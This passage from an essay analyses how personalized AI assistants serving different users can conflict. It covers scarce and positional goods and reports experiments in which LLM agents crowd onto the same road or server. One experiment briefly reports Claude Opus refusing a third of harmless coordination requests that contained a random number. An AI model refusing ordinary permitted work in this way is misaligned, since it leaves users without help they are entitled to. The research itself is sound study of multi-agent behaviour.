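| Different | Separable | One likes short answers, the other long ones | 10 | 10 |
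| Same | Rival | Both want the last Friday appointment | 10 | 5 |
| Different | Rival | They share a thermostat, and one wants 18°C while the other wants 22°C | 10 | 8 |

The patient who gets the appointment scores 10, and the other scores 0. With the thermostat, each user scores 10 at their favorite temperature and loses 1 point for each degree away from it. At any temperature from 18°C to 22°C, the two users lose a total of 4 points, so their average score is 8.

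Users' interests can conflict even when the users agree, as the two patients do about which appointment is best. Users can also disagree without conflict, because those who like answers of different lengths can both have what they want. An assistant that learns its user's tastes more accurately can help in any of the four cases, but it can't raise the maximal welfare in the last column.

The patients do disagree about outcomes, of course. Each prefers the outcome in which they get the slot themselves. If all users rank whole outcomes identically, the gap between ideal and maximal welfare is zero, as Sourbut and colleagues prove. They also prove a limit for other cases:

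ideal − maximal ≤ K × (m_1 + … + m_n)/n × (1 − CA).

m_i is the strength of user i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between utility functions. CA, or collective alignment, is 1 if everyone ranks the outcomes identically and falls as users' utilities move away from the group's. In a simple version, K is 1 and m_i is half the difference between the user's best and worst utilities. For the first road table, both strengths are 3 and CA is 1/3, so the limit is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the actual gap. For the table with the beach lover, the strengths are 1 and 3 and CA is 5/8, so the limit is 2 × 3/8 = 0.75. The actual gap there is 0, so differences in how users rank outcomes don't prove that there is a conflict, although they limit how large one can be.

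The result also depends on which outcomes are possible. The 100 users who split 60/40 between direct answers and caveats have rival interests if they all care equally and must share one policy. In that case, ideal welfare is 1 but maximal welfare is only 0.6. Giving each group its own version would raise maximal welfare to 1. A second free appointment on Friday would do the same for the two patients, but only the clinic can add it.

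Other measures of conflict can give different answers. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, score a group by the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals. If an analyst treats wanting direct answers and wanting caveats as incompatible, the 60/40 group scores 2 × 60 × 40/(100 × 99), or about 0.48, close to the limit of 0.5 for a large group with two goals. The two patients score 0 if the analyst records both their goals as "get the Friday appointment", because the measure treats identical goals as compatible. The analyst could fix both results by recording that separate versions make the users' goals compatible and that each patient wants the slot for themselves, but would then have to know which goals conflict before using the measure.

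Another approach divides the payoffs themselves. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* describes a result that every game splits in exactly one way into a common-interest part, where all players get the same payoff, and a zero-sum part, where one player's gains equal the other's losses. When the cars in the first road table take different roads, their passengers' payoffs of 6 and 2 split into a shared 4, plus 2 for one and −2 for the other. The split is useful for seeing what two people share, but a zero-sum part doesn't always mean that they have rival interests. In the second road table, the outcome with payoffs of 4 and 6 is the best one for both passengers, yet it splits into a shared 5, plus −1 for one and 1 for the other.

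### Objections to the measure

One objection is that an average adds up different people's utilities, which nobody knows how to put on a common scale. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 10 changes none of their preferences, but it can change the averages a great deal. Multiplying the first passenger's utilities by 10 in the first road table raises ideal welfare to 33, maximal welfare to 31 and the welfare reached to 16.5. The avoidable loss grows from 1 to 14.5, and the best average now comes from always giving the first passenger road A.

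This is a serious problem for measuring the gaps, but not for determining whether interests are rival. Ideal and maximal welfare are equal exactly when one outcome is best for everyone, and checking this requires only each person's own ranking of outcomes. Some avoidable losses can also be identified without comparing welfare between people. For example, taking turns on road A is better for both passengers than meeting there every day, whatever scale each of them uses.

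Anyone who chooses among outcomes that favor different users has to compare those users' interests. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly faithful assistants that also cooperate perfectly will reach an outcome that nobody can improve for one user without making another worse off. There can be many such outcomes, such as sending the first car down road A every day or sending the second car down it every day. To guarantee the highest average, the assistants must also give users the same relative weights as the average does. One way to compare users is to rescale each user's utilities so that their worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1, but this would give a patient in severe pain and a patient who wants a routine check-up equal claims to the Friday appointment.

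Another objection is that the measure counts mere disapproval as a conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 10 from their favorite version of an assistant, but Ben loses 3 because he dislikes the irreverent jokes that Ana's version tells her in private. If Ana would get nothing from any other version, the best average is (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5, so there is a gap of 1.5, although Ana has taken nothing that Ben could use. The gap is real, because Ana and Ben can't both have everything they want, but it doesn't follow that Ana owes Ben anything. An analyst can remove the gap by leaving Ben's disapproval out of the calculation, but someone has to decide which concerns to leave out. Some people have a much better reason than Ben to object to what another user's assistant says in private, such as a person whose partner's assistant advises the partner against apologizing.

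## Scarce goods and how far different tastes ease the competition

When Ana's assistant tells her jokes, it uses up nothing that Ben wants. Many other conflicts arise over a scarce good, meaning there isn't enough of it for everyone who wants it.

One person can use up some scarce goods, such as a clinic's last Friday appointment. Other goods get worse as more people use them. An extra car on a motorway slows everyone down a little but keeps nobody off it. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) calls a fixed limit "hard congestion" and a gradual slowdown "soft congestion". Its model lets one resource have both. In a parking garage, for example, drivers take longer to find a space as the garage fills up, and once it is full, no one else can park.

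Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning in social settings is always about allocating a limited resource, because things that benefit people tend to become scarce. They describe a school that trains a model to predict which students would pass their final exam if they got extra help. A more accurate model more often picks students who would benefit, but it doesn't add places, and students may compete to look qualified. They even count accuracy as a scarce resource, since a provider that chooses one model for everybody also decides which users get correct predictions. This is a good description of users who have to share one policy, but it fits users with separate versions less well.

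### Two books for two people

Suppose Ana and Ben can each take home one of two books, a novel and a cookbook, and there is one copy of each. Ana gets a utility of 10 from the novel and 2 from the cookbook. The table shows three possibilities for Ben:

| Ben's utility from the novel | Ben's utility from the cookbook | Ideal welfare | Maximal welfare | Average if a coin toss decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
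| 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 7.5 |

Ideal welfare is always 10, because Ana and Ben each have a favorite book worth 10. If Ben's tastes match Ana's, one of them has to take the cookbook, and the best average is (10 + 2)/2 = 6. If his tastes are the reverse of hers, each takes their favorite and the average is 10, even though there is still only one copy of each book. Scarcity therefore creates a conflict only when people also want the same things. In the last row, both prefer the novel, but Ben likes the cookbook almost as much, so giving Ana the novel and Ben the cookbook produces an average of (10 + 8)/2 = 9.

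Assistants that know nothing about their users should do as well, on average, as the coin toss. Full knowledge of both users' tastes raises that average by 4 when their tastes are opposite, by 1.5 when Ben likes both books, and not at all when their tastes are the same. Personalization can thus help people divide scarce things well, even though it doesn't produce more of them.

As with a single policy for everybody, the best choice depends on how strongly people feel. Ben ranks the novel first in both the top and bottom rows, but he loses 8 in one and 2 in the other if he gives it up.

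Ben also has a reason to hide how much he likes the cookbook. If his assistant reports his true values of 10 and 8, and the two assistants choose the allocation with the highest average utility, he gets the cookbook, with a utility of 8. If it reports 10 and 2, his claim looks the same as Ana's. A coin toss between them would then give him 9 on average, while Ana's average would fall from 10 to 6. He would have no such reason if he preferred the cookbook.

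In larger groups, even very varied tastes leave some conflict. Suppose ten people are sharing out ten books, and each person's favorite is equally likely to be any of the ten, whatever the others like. The chance that a particular book is nobody's favorite is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average, then, about 6.5 of the books are somebody's favorite, so about 6.5 people can get their first choice, compared with one if they all want the same book.

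### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a real market in books. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each person's agent, also running on Claude, then pitched, haggled and made deals with other people's agents on an open trading floor. The experiment was a more controlled sequel to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which agents bargained over prices.

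Participants also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could check how well the agents predicted their tastes. On average, an agent ordered 61% of the pairs of books the same way as its user, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs. Guessing would have matched 22 or 23. Anthropic considers the result surprisingly good after such a short conversation.

This much knowledge would help Ana and Ben only a little. Suppose their tastes are opposite, each assistant has a 61% chance of identifying its user's favorite, and a coin toss decides who gets the book when both assistants ask for the same one. The average would be 6.88, compared with 6 if the assistants guessed at random and 10 if they always identified the favorite.

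According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their users. This is encouraging for personalization because an assistant that has worked with someone for months should know far more about them than one that has chatted with them for five minutes. But the books probably suited such a market unusually well, since readers' tastes vary a lot and nobody needs a particular novel the way a patient may need a particular appointment.

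*τ-Rec-Books* (2026), a test of agents that recommend books, also found that missing information matters more than skill. Agents succeeded in 97.5% of tasks when they had all the user's requirements at the start. Success fell to 75.6% when they had to ask for some requirements, and to 28.3% when the user never stated some of them. A better search tool added only 7.1 percentage points. The agents could have avoided much of the first drop, because every agent did well on tasks that called for questions once it was told to ask them. Unstated requirements were harder because agents had to infer them from the books the user rejected. Since the users were not competing with anyone, the test measures how well agents learn tastes, but not how much that knowledge helps when tastes coincide.

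In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model an agent ran on affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. If two users want the same copy of a book, a better negotiating agent can change which of them gets it, but the other will still go without.

According to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a *Financial Times* story, agents told to be tough did slightly better for their users. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their users ranked lower so that everybody could take a book home. A user like Ben in the bottom row of the table loses little from this, but a user like Ana loses a lot. An agent that has to guess its user's ranking often won't know which kind of user it has.

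### When tastes differ but places get crowded

Different tastes help less when a good gets worse as more people use it. Suppose 100 people each spend a day at either a beach or a lake, and each loses 0.1 for every person at the place they choose, including themselves. If everyone values the beach at 10 and the lake at 6, 70 people go to the beach and 30 to the lake. Everyone gets 3, and nobody can gain by moving. If half instead value the lake at 10 and the beach at 6, 50 go to each and everyone gets 5.

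That is a clear improvement, but it is still below the 9.9 that anyone would get with their favorite place to themselves. Opposite tastes removed the whole gap for Ana and Ben because nobody else wanted Ana's novel. Here, each person still shares their favorite place with 49 others who have the same taste.

When everyone prefers the beach, some of the loss is avoidable. The best split sends 60 people there and 40 to the lake, for an average of 3.2 instead of 3. People don't reach this split by themselves because the beach is still worth 4 to each of them, compared with 2 for the lake. This is the same kind of externality as with the two cars. Su and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, charges equal to the loss each user causes the others make the best split an equilibrium. In this example, a charge worth 2 at the beach would be enough, provided the visitors get the money back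 in equal shares.

### Fifty agents and two roads

Differences in taste can't ease the competition if everybody wants the same thing, such as the quicker of two roads. How much capacity is wasted then depends on how the assistants choose. In an experiment by Ezaki and colleagues with two identical roads, the travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers who used it. If the drivers split evenly, each trip takes 60 minutes, which is the lowest possible average. A driver alone on a road would take less than 22 minutes.

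Fifty agents, all running on the same small GPT model, each chose a road in 60 successive rounds. They saw the rules, their own last five journeys and a public message that was the same for all of them. Ezaki and colleagues ran each version of the message ten times:

| Public message | Typical travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
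| The same name, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes |

With no message, almost every agent changed roads every day, so the crowd moved from one road to the other. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the same road. Most of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. They avoided the empty road because they expected everyone else to go there. The pattern persisted in all ten groups when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds. If the agents had chosen by coin toss, their trips would have averaged about 61 minutes, shorter than with any of the messages.

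Conflict over the roads added about 38 minutes to the journey, the difference between having a road to oneself and sharing both roads evenly. The agents' choices added another 35. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. The agents were therefore failing their own users as well as slowing down the group, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma the loss comes from agents serving their own users too well.

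The warning had a smaller effect in the same direction on other models, adding about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the small GPT model could reason before choosing, its time under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But more reasoning does not reliably prevent crowding. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and took about 92 minutes.

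### A server that had recovered

Unlike a road, a server can turn jobs away. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each to finish before a deadline, on either of two simulated servers. Server A had failed, but after recovering it could finish six jobs per round, while Server B could finish two. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable.

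The agents first had to discover that server A was working again, and many never tried it. In one version of the test, adding 69 words about how a failed server could recover reduced GPT-6 Luna's share of missed deadlines from 61% to 7%. The added text did not include A's recovery time or an instruction to try it.

Ezaki and colleagues next tested what agents do when they all learn of the same success. Nine agents had unfinished jobs and one round left, and all of them saw a record of a job that server A had just completed. Eight jobs could still finish, six on server A and two on server B. The test was run 24 times with each of five models. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all of their requests to A, so about six jobs finished and B got little or no use. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favored B and finished only 4.88 jobs on average.

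One of the nine jobs had to fail, but the other two or more failures were avoidable. As on the roads, this was not an equilibrium, because if eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of success there and is certain to succeed on B. Telling Haiku and Luna that nine agents were still competing did not solve the problem. Haiku chose A every time, whether or not it was told the number.

The good news itself helped Sol's groups, which finished an average of 6.00 jobs with it and 2.12 without it. Everyone making the same choice doesn't always cause a loss either. In further tests with Luna and Haiku, the avoidable loss disappeared when only six jobs remained or when the agents had two rounds left, because A could then finish every job by itself. The loss appears when too many users want one option while another has room to spare.

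### Why assistants on one model choose alike

A language model turns the text it reads into a probability for each possible reply. Two assistants that run on the same model and read the same text therefore have the same probabilities, even if they never communicate. Their choices can still differ by chance, but not often if the model strongly favors one option. If it chooses server A 99% of the time, nine assistants will all choose A in 91% of cases.

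This happened in the server test, where the nine agents read identical prompts. A strong preference for the recovered server is sensible in one agent but wasteful when all nine share it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes the general point that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to unwanted results for a whole group.

Randomness helps up to a point, but chance will sometimes send too many agents to one server. If each of the nine agents had independently chosen A with a probability of about 74%, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average, and no other probability does better. Similarly, if two assistants each toss a coin to choose between two free appointments, they choose the same one half the time.

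Ezaki and colleagues next tested whether different information would help. They gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1 without any explanation of what it was for. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others they all had different ones:

| Jobs finished, out of a possible eight | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
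| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The last two columns used the same 24 numbers equally often and differed only in how the numbers were grouped. Sol chose A almost equally often in both, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones. In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually did when it was higher. So when the members of a group had different numbers, some of them went to B, but when they shared a high number, most of the group could go there at once.

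This worked only for models that let the number affect their choice. Haiku always chose A regardless of its number, and Luna almost always did. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. An explicit rule helped Haiku, which finished 7.46 jobs on average when the rule directed agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A. A looser rule directed agents with low numbers to B and let the others choose. Under that rule, many of Luna's free agents also chose B, and its average fell from 6.25 jobs to 5.25.

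Personalization already gives every assistant different information, such as its user's calendar and home address. Some of this reflects real differences in need. An assistant whose user works in the mornings will look for an afternoon appointment, which leaves the morning ones for other patients. But personal details don't spread users out if the model treats them as irrelevant to the choice. On the two roads, each agent's prompt included its own recent journeys and a phrase about how much it minded delays, yet nearly all the agents still took the same road after the warning.

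Giving agents different public messages did help there. In groups of 20, the average travel time was 71 minutes when all the agents saw yesterday's travel times and 95 when all of them got the warning. The average fell to 65 when five got the warning and the other 15 saw the travel times. Mixing the messages helped because about 70% of agents who saw the travel times took the road that had been less crowded, which was too many, while only about 4% of warned agents did. With both groups present, close to half of all agents took that road.

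People differed enough without any such help. Ezaki and colleagues had 240 people play the road game in groups of 20, and travel times averaged about 62 minutes both with and without the warning. Some people habitually took the road that had been less crowded and others habitually avoided it, whereas the GPT agents were much more alike.

In groups that mixed people with agents, the people had shorter journeys. With 15 agents and five people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. If this happened on real roads, users who let an assistant choose their route would have longer journeys. The game doesn't show that it would happen, since its agents had no actual users and their prompts told them to consider how others might react.

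### When variety is not enough

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that building users' assistants on different models can help or hurt, depending on how scarce the good is. In each round, seven agents decided whether to try to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. They were given the number that had tried in recent rounds, but not the resource's capacity or the total number of agents. An agent scored a point if it tried and there was room for everyone who tried, or if it held back and there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

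Johnson compared groups of identical models with groups of different models, with and without a simple form of learning, and also let some agents form groups with others that behaved similarly. In the baseline, each agent tried to use the resource at random, at a rate that matched the capacity. When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, the baseline overloaded it least often and identical models that learned overloaded it most often. When it had room for more than about half, different models that learned did best and almost never overloaded it.

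This happens because agents that learn from the same history can start to make the same choices. In the version with groups, the seven agents usually settled into two groups of three and one loner. Three agents acting together will overload a resource with room for two but fit easily into one with room for four. Identical models that learned could all make the same choice, which is even worse when there is little room. Variety between models therefore helps only to the extent that it makes the agents' choices less alike, and that effect may not last if they all learn from the same results.

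Johnson set the random baseline's rate using the true capacity, an advantage real assistants would lack. Even so, with room for two of the seven, the baseline would overload the resource in about 32% of rounds. Johnson also reports that when there was room for only one, some agents won 84% of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in about 92% of rounds. Most of these wins must have come from correctly holding back, so they don't show that anyone got much use out of the resource.

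The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, and Johnson's own code controlled how they learned and formed groups. The results are therefore weak evidence about how today's assistants would behave, but the arithmetic of groups and capacity applies to any model. With room for only two of seven agents, five have to go without in every round, whatever model they use and however well they coordinate. If all seven users want the same thing, their tastes can't settle which five go without, so some other rule has to decide, such as a lottery, a queue or a cap on how often each agent may try.

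## Positional goods, where one user's gain lowers another's rank

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. A place in the top tenth of a school is an example, because a school with 100 students can't put more than ten of them there, however well it teaches. By contrast, a resource with room for all seven of Johnson's agents would have ended their conflict, and a clinic can hire another doctor to offer more Friday appointments.

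Fred Hirsch, a British economist, introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2024) quotes his broad definition, which covers anything that is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that crowding makes worse. By that definition, the Friday appointment and an uncrowded beach are positional too. Later economists such as Robert Frank and Ugo Pagano limit the term to goods that people value for how they compare with what others have. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it leaves out shortages that more supply can end.

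In Pagano's account, when one person consumes a positive amount of a positional good, someone else must consume a negative amount. For example, aristocratic families in medieval San Gimignano, in Tuscany, built about eighty towers, mostly to show their power. A family with a tall tower gained standing at its neighbors' expense. If every family had added a floor, they would all have paid for the work and none would have moved up. Frank argues that such "positional arms races" justify a high tax on some luxuries. Critics reply that rich people who buy luxuries early, such as the first mobile phones, help pay for things that later become cheap for everyone.

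### Rank and usefulness

An early mobile phone let its owner make calls and also impress people. Mass production gave everyone the calls, but a phone that everyone owns no longer impresses anybody. Many positional goods are mixed in this way, and a simple formula separates the two parts:

utility = usefulness + (value of rank × status).

Xiao measures status as the share of people who have less of the good, plus half the share who have the same amount. Average status is then 1/2 however the good is distributed. If everyone in a large population has a different amount, status runs evenly from 0 to 1. If everyone has the same amount, each person's status is 1/2. More production can therefore raise usefulness but not average status.

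The value of priority boarding on a plane depends almost entirely on rank, because if every passenger buys it, the line is the same as before. The value of a nursing degree depends only partly on rank. A nurse's knowledge of how to treat patients stays useful when every other nurse has it too, but the degree no longer puts its owner ahead of other applicants. Similarly, an AI tutor that doubled what all 100 students in a class knew would do them a lot of good, but there would still be only ten places in the top tenth.

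Differences in taste can reduce the conflict, as they did with the two books. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 10 from being ranked above the other and nothing from being ranked below. Ideal welfare is 10 and maximal welfare is 5. If Ben gets only 2 from being ahead, ideal welfare falls to 6, while maximal welfare is still 5, with Ana ranked first. If Ben doesn't care about the ranking, there is no conflict. When a user is indifferent to a ranking, an assistant personalized to that user's preferences can avoid competing for it, which helps the users who do care.

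### A contest for a prize

Competing for rank also costs effort. Suppose Ana and Ben both want a prize that is worth 100 to either of them, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If Ana spends x and Ben spends y, Ana's expected gain is

100 × x/(x + y) − x.

If Ana spends x and Ben spends y, one more unit of spending raises Ana's expected prize by about 100y/(x + y)² and costs 1, so she stops when the two are equal. Ben does the same, and in equilibrium they spend equal amounts, so 100/(4x) = 1 and x = 25. Each still has an even chance of winning, worth 50, but nets 25 after spending, while a coin toss would have given each of them 50.

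Promises to spend less are hard to keep. If both agreed to spend 5, each would net 45 on average, but Ana could secretly spend 17, win 77% of the time and net 60. More competitors increase the waste. With ten people, each spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance and nets 1 on average, so together they spend 90 competing for a prize worth 100.

If AI assistants lower the cost of a unit of effort from 1 to c, Ana and Ben each put in 25/c units in equilibrium, which still costs them 25 each. When c is 0.1, they each put in ten times as much effort as before, but have the same even chance and net the same 25.

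Each of them still has a reason to want the assistant. The table shows what happens if it halves the cost of effort:

| Who has the assistant | Ana's chance of winning | Ana nets | Ben nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Only Ana | 67% | 44 | 11 |
| Both | 50% | 25 | 25 |

When two users compete for a positional good, each does better with the assistant whatever the other does, so both buy it and neither gains on the other. If the assistant costs 5, each nets 20 instead of the 25 they would have had if neither had bought it. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each assistant serves its user well.

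The extra effort also affects people outside the contest. Henderson's *some status games are worth playing* summarizes the economist Roger Congleton's comparison of climbers who race to the highest peaks with scientists who compete for prestige. The climbers' efforts do little for anyone else, but the scientists' produce knowledge. Ten times as much research could be very good for the public even if the scientists gained nothing, while ten times as many job applications would mostly give employers more to read.

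### AI help with job applications

Much of the value of a cover letter is positional, since it helps an applicant by being better than competing letters. But a letter can also help an employer judge who would do the job well, and better writing may make that easier.

An experiment from before AI-written letters became common supports the second point. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) studied nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labor market, some of whom got help from software that improved their writing but did not generate it. Employers hired those with help 8% more often and at 10% higher wages. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired, perhaps because clearer résumés made ability easier to judge. The comparison doesn't show how many of the extra hires took jobs that would otherwise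 have gone to jobseekers without help.

In April 2023, the freelance job site Freelancer.com gave some members a generative AI tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined more than 5 million applications for over 100,000 jobs, submitted before and after the launch. They measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job post. Access to the tool raised this measure by 19%, and workers who had previously written generic letters improved the most. Access also raised the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by about 5%, from 7.4% to 7.8%, but that estimate depends heavily on the assumptions behind it.

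A well-matched letter became less valuable after the launch. The link between a good match and being contacted fell by 52%, and the link with getting an offer disappeared. The link with being contacted fell by 70% for letters written with the tool, but also by 36% for letters written without it, though some people who didn't use the tool may have used other AI tools. Applicants who had written their own letters were hurt by other people's use of AI, because employers could not be sure who had written a letter.

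Employers instead relied more on reputation. The link between a worker's reputation score on the site and being contacted grew by 22%, which favors established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled or completed during the first few months.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to estimate how hiring and wages change when letters stop being informative. Before AI tools spread, a letter one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances as much as cutting the asking price by $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. Such letters were what economists call a signal, an action that takes effort and reveals something hidden. Able workers found good letters easier to write, so they put more effort into them, and employers could learn something about a worker's ability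 from the result.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market without this signal. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and the total gain to workers and employers fell by 1%. Workers bore the loss. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages more than made up for less able hires. Able workers lost out because they tended to have higher costs, which made it harder for them to compete on price alone.

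The simulation isolates one effect of AI and leaves out others, such as its effect on how well people do the work. Those other effects may partly explain why Cui and colleagues saw no fall in wages. Average wages could also stay the same while different people get the jobs. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible traits explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so reputation is a poor substitute for letters when employers judge applicants.

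The contest model predicts that when letters become easier to write, applicants will write more elaborate ones and put in the same total work, but these applicants sent over three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of requesting them. The model assumes that effort always counts for the same amount, whereas these employers stopped rewarding it. If an employer used a coin toss for half its decisions and the contest for the rest, Ana and Ben would each spend 12.5 and net 37.5. Ignoring letters can therefore save applicants a lot of work, but the employer also loses whatever the letters revealed.

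In two other field experiments, reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they put more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

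### AI help with college applications

AI help can even lower an applicant's chances. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. The program prohibited AI writing, but by 2025 detection software flagged 56% of applicants, and 69% of international applicants, as having sent at least one essay written mainly by AI. Essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially in grammar, style and clarity.

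In 2023 and 2024, however, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user, who sent two or three such essays. Isley and colleagues compared applicants with similar grades, test scores, recommendations and work experience. When they also compared essays of similar quality, the gap grew to about 6 points, which suggests that better writing had offset part of it. They can't rule out that some other difference between applicants who used AI and those who didn't explains the gap.

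The program did not screen essays for AI, but its staff could often recognize AI writing. Given one essay by a person and one by AI, they would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after Isley and colleagues accounted for the essays' measured quality and whether AI had written them. An applicant whose own writing resembles a chatbot's could therefore receive lower marks without having used one.

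An assistant that had learned its user's own style might write an application essay without raising suspicion that an AI wrote it. That would give an advantage to the first few applicants who had one. If every applicant had one, readers might trust no essay, and the number of places would be the same as before.

### Many rankings instead of one

Vlad Tarko is more hopeful about status contests in *Polycentric status contests* (2026). Tarko accepts that they become more prominent as societies get richer, but argues that markets tend to split the worst of them into many competing hierarchies. In Tarko's view, markets also eliminate some positional goods and turn damaging contests into more useful ones, while governments often prop up a single hierarchy.

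Two people can both be on top if they care about different rankings, which is the strongest reply to the claim that rank must always be scarce. If Ana cares only about chess and Ben only about running, Ana can be the best player in town while Ben is the fastest runner. Their ideal and maximal welfare are then equal, as they were when Ana and Ben wanted different books.

If 100 people split into ten clubs of ten, there are ten champions instead of one, but still only ten people in the top tenth of their club. The gain is larger when people take part in several rankings and care most about the one where they do best. If everyone took part in ten rankings and their results in each were independent, about 65% of people would be in the top tenth of at least one. In practice the share would be lower, because some people have more time, money or talent for almost everything.

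Hobbies fit this reply well. Someone who always comes last at a chess club can join a weaker club or take up gardening, and loses little by leaving. Similarly, according to a post published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, teenage hippies, skaters and computer nerds each think their own clique is the coolest. A personalized assistant that knows its user is patient and good with plants could suggest the local flower show, where that user has a better chance of doing well, but this kind of suggestion won't satisfy a runner who wants to be the fastest in the country.

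Admissions fit much less well. Applicants can choose where to apply, and a music school looks for different things from an engineering school, but they can't choose how any school ranks them. The school also controls more than esteem, since someone who wants to be a surgeon needs a place at medical school even if people admire them for something else. Drawing on Congleton's work, Henderson similarly contrasts contests in small groups with those that involve a whole society. A person who dislikes the society-wide contest may have to keep competing, because refusing to "dress for success" can reduce their income as well as their status.

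A defender of the many-hierarchies view could answer that governments help maintain this kind of single hierarchy, for example by requiring a particular degree for a job. Opening other routes into a profession would help some people, but it would do little for this year's applicants, and surgeons would still need training places, which are scarce like any other limited resource.

When people can't leave a ranking, making it less precise may help them. Xiao finds that coarser grades or a lottery for school places can make students better off on average, unless a few of them are far above the rest in ability. Suppose the value that students put on the top rank is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each works just hard enough to stay ahead of those who value it less. A student who values it at 5 ends up in the middle, which is worth 2.5 to them but takes effort equivalent to 1.25. If the school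 drew lots instead, the same student would get 2.5 on average without the effort. The student who values it at 10 would do equally well under either system, because first place takes effort equivalent to 5 and leaves a net gain of 5, the same as the lottery's average. Across all students, the lottery raises the average net gain from about 1.7 to 2.5.

The people who run the contest may prefer precise rankings. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, ask how an organization should rank people who care about status in order to get the most output from them. They find that the top category should always contain exactly one person. If abilities are spread evenly, as in the lottery example, the ranking should also have many categories. A school that wants its students to work as hard as possible therefore has a reason to rank them precisely, even though this leaves them worse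 off. It may also have better reasons, since a lottery can't pick out the students who would make the best surgeons.

### How much demand will turn to rank

If AI makes ordinary goods very cheap, people may spend more of their income on goods that remain exclusive. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas predicts such a shift toward goods and services whose value depends on the person who provides them, such as live performance, teaching and care. One reason is that people's desire to compare well with others is never satisfied. In an experiment Imas describes, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that a random group couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not paying to impress anyone.

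In another experiment, people bid for art prints. A human-made print was worth 44% more to them if it was the only copy instead of one of many, but an AI-generated print was worth only 21% more. Imas suggests that people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, even if told that only one copy exists.

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that these tastes will dominate spending. In a comment on the essay, he points out that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers, presumably because inventors have given them so many other things to buy. AI could speed up such invention. Imas replies that machine-made goods replaced craft when most households could afford little else, and that spending may shift again once those goods are cheap enough.

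The experiments show that some people will pay for exclusivity, but they don't show what share of its income a much richer society would spend on it. Trammell's objection is therefore serious. Imas's category also includes a lot that isn't positional. A patient who values a nurse's attention loses nothing when the patient in the next bed gets the same care, whereas the owner of a unique print loses exclusivity once someone else has a copy.

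## Objections to other people's AI and decisions that bind everyone

A religious believer may want no one's AI assistant to mock their faith. Personalization can keep such jokes out of the believer's own conversations, but the believer also objects to them in other people's conversations. The believer isn't competing with the people who enjoy the jokes for a scarce good or trying to outrank them.

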